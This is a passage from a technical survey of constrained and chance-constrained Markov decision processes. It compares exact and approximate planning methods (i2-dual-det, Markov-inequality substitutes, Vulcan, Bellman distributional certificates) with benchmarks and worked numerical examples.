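Schmalz and Trevizan's algorithm, i2-dual-det, solves the integer program on a growing part of the process. It treats unexplored states as goals and gives each an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost. After each solution, it explores the unexplored states that the current policy can reach and solves the program again. The policy is optimal once it reaches only explored states.

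### Benchmarks

Schmalz and Trevizan compared the three methods on 30 runs of each problem, with 30 minutes, one processor core and 4 GB of memory per run. The table gives the number of runs solved to proven optimality and, in brackets, the average time in seconds over those runs. For i2-dual-det, it shows the variant without $M$.

| Problem | Integer program alone | Hong and Williams | i2-dual-det |
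|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, 4 × 4 grid | 0 | 26 (142) | 25 (606) |
| Search and rescue, 5 × 5 grid | 0 | 30 (229) | 0 |
| One elevator, 8 limits on waiting and travel | 30 (10) | 10 (14) | 30 (69) |
| Printer, limits easily met | 0 | 30 (21) | 0 |
| Printer, strict limits on cost and failure | 0 | 0 | 30 (17) |
| Driving with flat tyres, 2 limits | 30 (372) | 30 (349) | 30 (30) |
| Driving with flat tyres, 4 limits | 30 (583) | 0 | 30 (45) |

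The price-based method does best when the limits are loose. On the printer problem with loose limits, the best unconstrained policy, which the method computes first, is already feasible. The method fails on the strict version, where i2-dual-det succeeds every time. The integer program alone is competitive only on small problems.

Listing policies one by one is also slow when a problem is infeasible. On a three-block stacking problem that no policy could solve within the limit, i2-dual-det reported infeasibility within a second, while Hong and Williams's method had gone through 3,000 policies after 30 minutes without an answer. These comparisons come from i2-dual-det's developers, and the methods' ranking varies so much between problems that a different selection of problems could favor either method.

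Lagrange multipliers are more reliable when the agent may randomize, because the Lagrangian bound then equals the optimum. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) introduces CARL, which searches for the best multipliers by solving a series of unconstrained problems, then combines the resulting policies into an optimal randomized one. CARL solved 50% more problems than the previous best method on existing benchmarks.

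### Limiting the average instead of the probability

Solving a chance constraint exactly requires a counter for the accumulated cost, which can make the state space enormous. A simple substitute limits the expected cost instead. It relies on Markov's inequality, which holds for any total cost $C$ that is never negative and any $b > 0$:

$$\Pr[C \ge b] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{b}.$$

The inequality holds because runs with total cost at least $b$ contribute at least $b \cdot \Pr[C \ge b]$ to the expected cost. If every total above the budget is at least $b$, a policy with $\mathbb{E}[C] \le \delta b$ therefore exceeds the budget with probability at most $\delta$.

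In the three-item example with $B = 4$ and $\delta = 0.25$, overspending means a cost of at least 5, so the substitute requires an expected cost of at most 1.25. The best policy under this limit takes item 1 with probability 5/12 and never takes the other two.

| Policy | Expected cost | Probability of overspending | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best under the substitute | 1.25 | 0 | 2.92 |
| Items 1 and 3 together with probability 1/4 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
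| Item 1 alone | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Best under the chance constraint | 4.25 | 0.25 | 9.25 |

The substitute loses more than two thirds of the achievable value, and its best policy never overspends, although some overspending is allowed. The substitute even rules out always taking item 1, which never exceeds the budget. The limit cannot be any looser because, as the second row shows, a policy with an expected cost of 1.25 can overspend in exactly a quarter of its runs.

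The substitute makes the problem much smaller. In the earlier example with 100 states and a budget of 1,000, it needs 50,000 variables instead of about 50 million, and this number does not grow with the budget. The resulting policy also doesn't need to depend on past spending. In *Approximating Optimal Policies for Agents with Limited Execution Resources*, Dolgov and Durfee (2003) defend giving up some reward for a guarantee on the probability of overusing resources, which they consider crucial in mission-critical applications. Finding an optimal deterministic policy is still NP-hard under the substitute, but the integer program and the approximation schemes for expected costs apply.

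Khonji warns that policies obtained this way can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. For example, if $\delta = 0.001$ and the only item costs exactly $B$, an agent that uses $b = B$ can take it in at most one run in a thousand, although taking it never breaks the budget. The substitute may also leave no feasible policy. If the three-item process began with a compulsory cost of 2 and the budget rose to 6, the substitute would require an expected cost of at most $0.25 \cdot 7 = 1.75$, which is less than the compulsory cost alone. Subtracting the compulsory cost from both $C$ and $b$ before applying the inequality restores the previous limit of 1.25 for the items.

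Hoeffding's inequality can give a much better limit when the total is a sum of many independent costs. Suppose there are 100 costs between 0 and 1, the budget is 50 and $\delta = 0.05$. Markov's inequality requires an expected total of at most 2.5, but Hoeffding's requires only

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le 50 - \sqrt{\frac{100 \ln 20}{2}} \approx 37.8.$$

In an MDP, however, the costs at different steps are usually not independent, since they all depend on where earlier actions have led.

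The term "chance-constrained MDP" sometimes refers to another problem, where the uncertainty is in the reward table instead of the course of a run. In *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022) maximize the expected reward that a policy achieves with a given confidence when the distribution of the rewards is only partly known. For several kinds of partial knowledge, this reduces to a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle efficiently. The hardness results for random total costs do not apply to this problem.

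### A risk limit for each history

*Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) uses a stricter constraint that a planner can check on one history at a time. The motivating example is an underwater vehicle that explores unknown terrain and may hit an obstacle. A failure ends the run, and the planner must keep the overall probability of failure below a limit. The limit may rise with the expected reward, but only at a constant or decreasing rate.

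Let $r_t$ be the immediate probability of failure of the action taken at step $t$ of a history without failures. Ayton and Williams assign the history the risk score

$$\frac{1 - \prod_t (1 - r_t)}{\prod_t (1 - r_t)}$$

and assign every history that ends in failure a score of 0. They prove that the average score over all histories equals the policy's probability of failure. With two actions in a row that each fail with probability 0.05, the agent survives with probability 0.9025 and the score is $0.0975/0.9025 \approx 0.108$. Multiplying this score by 0.9025 gives back the probability of failure, 0.0975. If no surviving history has a score above $\delta$, the policy therefore fails with probability at most $\delta$.

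Each history gets the same risk limit, so the planner no longer has to divide the permitted risk among different outcomes. This makes the problem easier but can lose a large reward. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent may collect a reward at a 20% risk of failure, and $\delta = 0.1$. Collecting it whenever possible gives an overall risk of exactly 10%, but the score after a successful collection is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. This exceeds $\delta$, so the agent may not collect the reward and earns nothing.

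Vulcan searches under this constraint with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of examining them all. The search concentrates on actions that have done well and occasionally tries neglected ones. When a sampled history exceeds its limit, Vulcan deletes the last action. If a state has no actions left, Vulcan deletes the action that led there. Before returning a policy, it runs a cleanup step to check the immediate outcomes that sampling missed. If the search ends early, the risk guarantee covers only the part of the tree that Vulcan has explored.

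Ayton and Williams report that Vulcan ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that explore the whole state space, and over 10 times faster than heuristic search on large problems. On problems small enough to solve exactly, its policies averaged a few percent below the optimum. It also took three minutes to find a policy for a problem with about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ states. They do not expect it to do well when a few states recur many times over a long horizon, because it treats every history separately.

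### Certifying safety from data

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities also has to estimate its risk of exceeding its budget. If it simulates each policy separately, it learns little about one policy from the results for another, and there are exponentially many policies. Lu and Yi avoid this problem with what they call a Bellman distributional certificate.

For a policy that chooses its action $a$ from the state $s$, the step $h$ and the remaining budget $b$, let $F_h(s,b)$ be the probability of running out of budget. It follows the recursion

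$$F_h(s,b) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, F_{h+1}\big(s',\, b - c_h(s,a)\big),$$

where $c_h$ includes the discounting and rounding. The certificate replaces $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ with the distribution that makes this sum largest among all those compatible with the data. If the true transition probabilities are among them, the result can only overestimate the risk.

The certificate also accounts for outcomes that never appeared in the samples. Suppose there are 40 state-action pairs, each with at most two possible next states, and all 1,000 samples from one pair led to the same state. At 95% confidence, the certificate still allows a probability of about 1.35% that the agent moves to a worse state from that pair.

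Each set of compatible distributions is defined for a state and an action rather than for a policy, so the agent can use the same samples to certify every policy at once, including one it chooses after seeing the data. Lu and Yi prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer samples in the worst case.

Lu and Yi's algorithm reduces the data needed but not the computation, and they assume a planner is available to do that computation. If no policy passes the test with the required safety margin, the algorithm returns the problem as unresolved.

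For randomized policies, they give a second algorithm that improves a policy's parameters step by step from sampled runs and then tests the result on fresh ones. With one constraint, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the test takes about 2,950 runs. The optimization guarantees only that, on average, the result is close to a point where small changes bring no further improvement, which may be far from the best policy. *Learning Deterministic Policies With Policy Gradients In Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and Mussi, 2025) also adjusts policy parameters by gradient steps, but aims to learn deterministic policies.

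Lu and Yi tested the certificate on a simulated 14-node power grid with a battery at one node. The agent charges the battery, discharges it or leaves it idle, and the discounted overload of the lines may exceed 0.3 with probability at most 0.15. They compared the certificate with a method based on Markov's inequality, which limits the expected overload to $0.15 \cdot 0.3 = 0.045$.

With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, the certificate led to the best deterministic policy, worth 4.464, in all 60 trials. The Markov-based method returned no policy in any trial with 10,000 samples or fewer. With a million samples it averaged 4.455, and even with the true transition probabilities it could not do noticeably better. It lost only about 0.2% of the value, compared with more than two thirds in the three-item example, so the substitute's main disadvantage in this problem was that it needed much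 more data.
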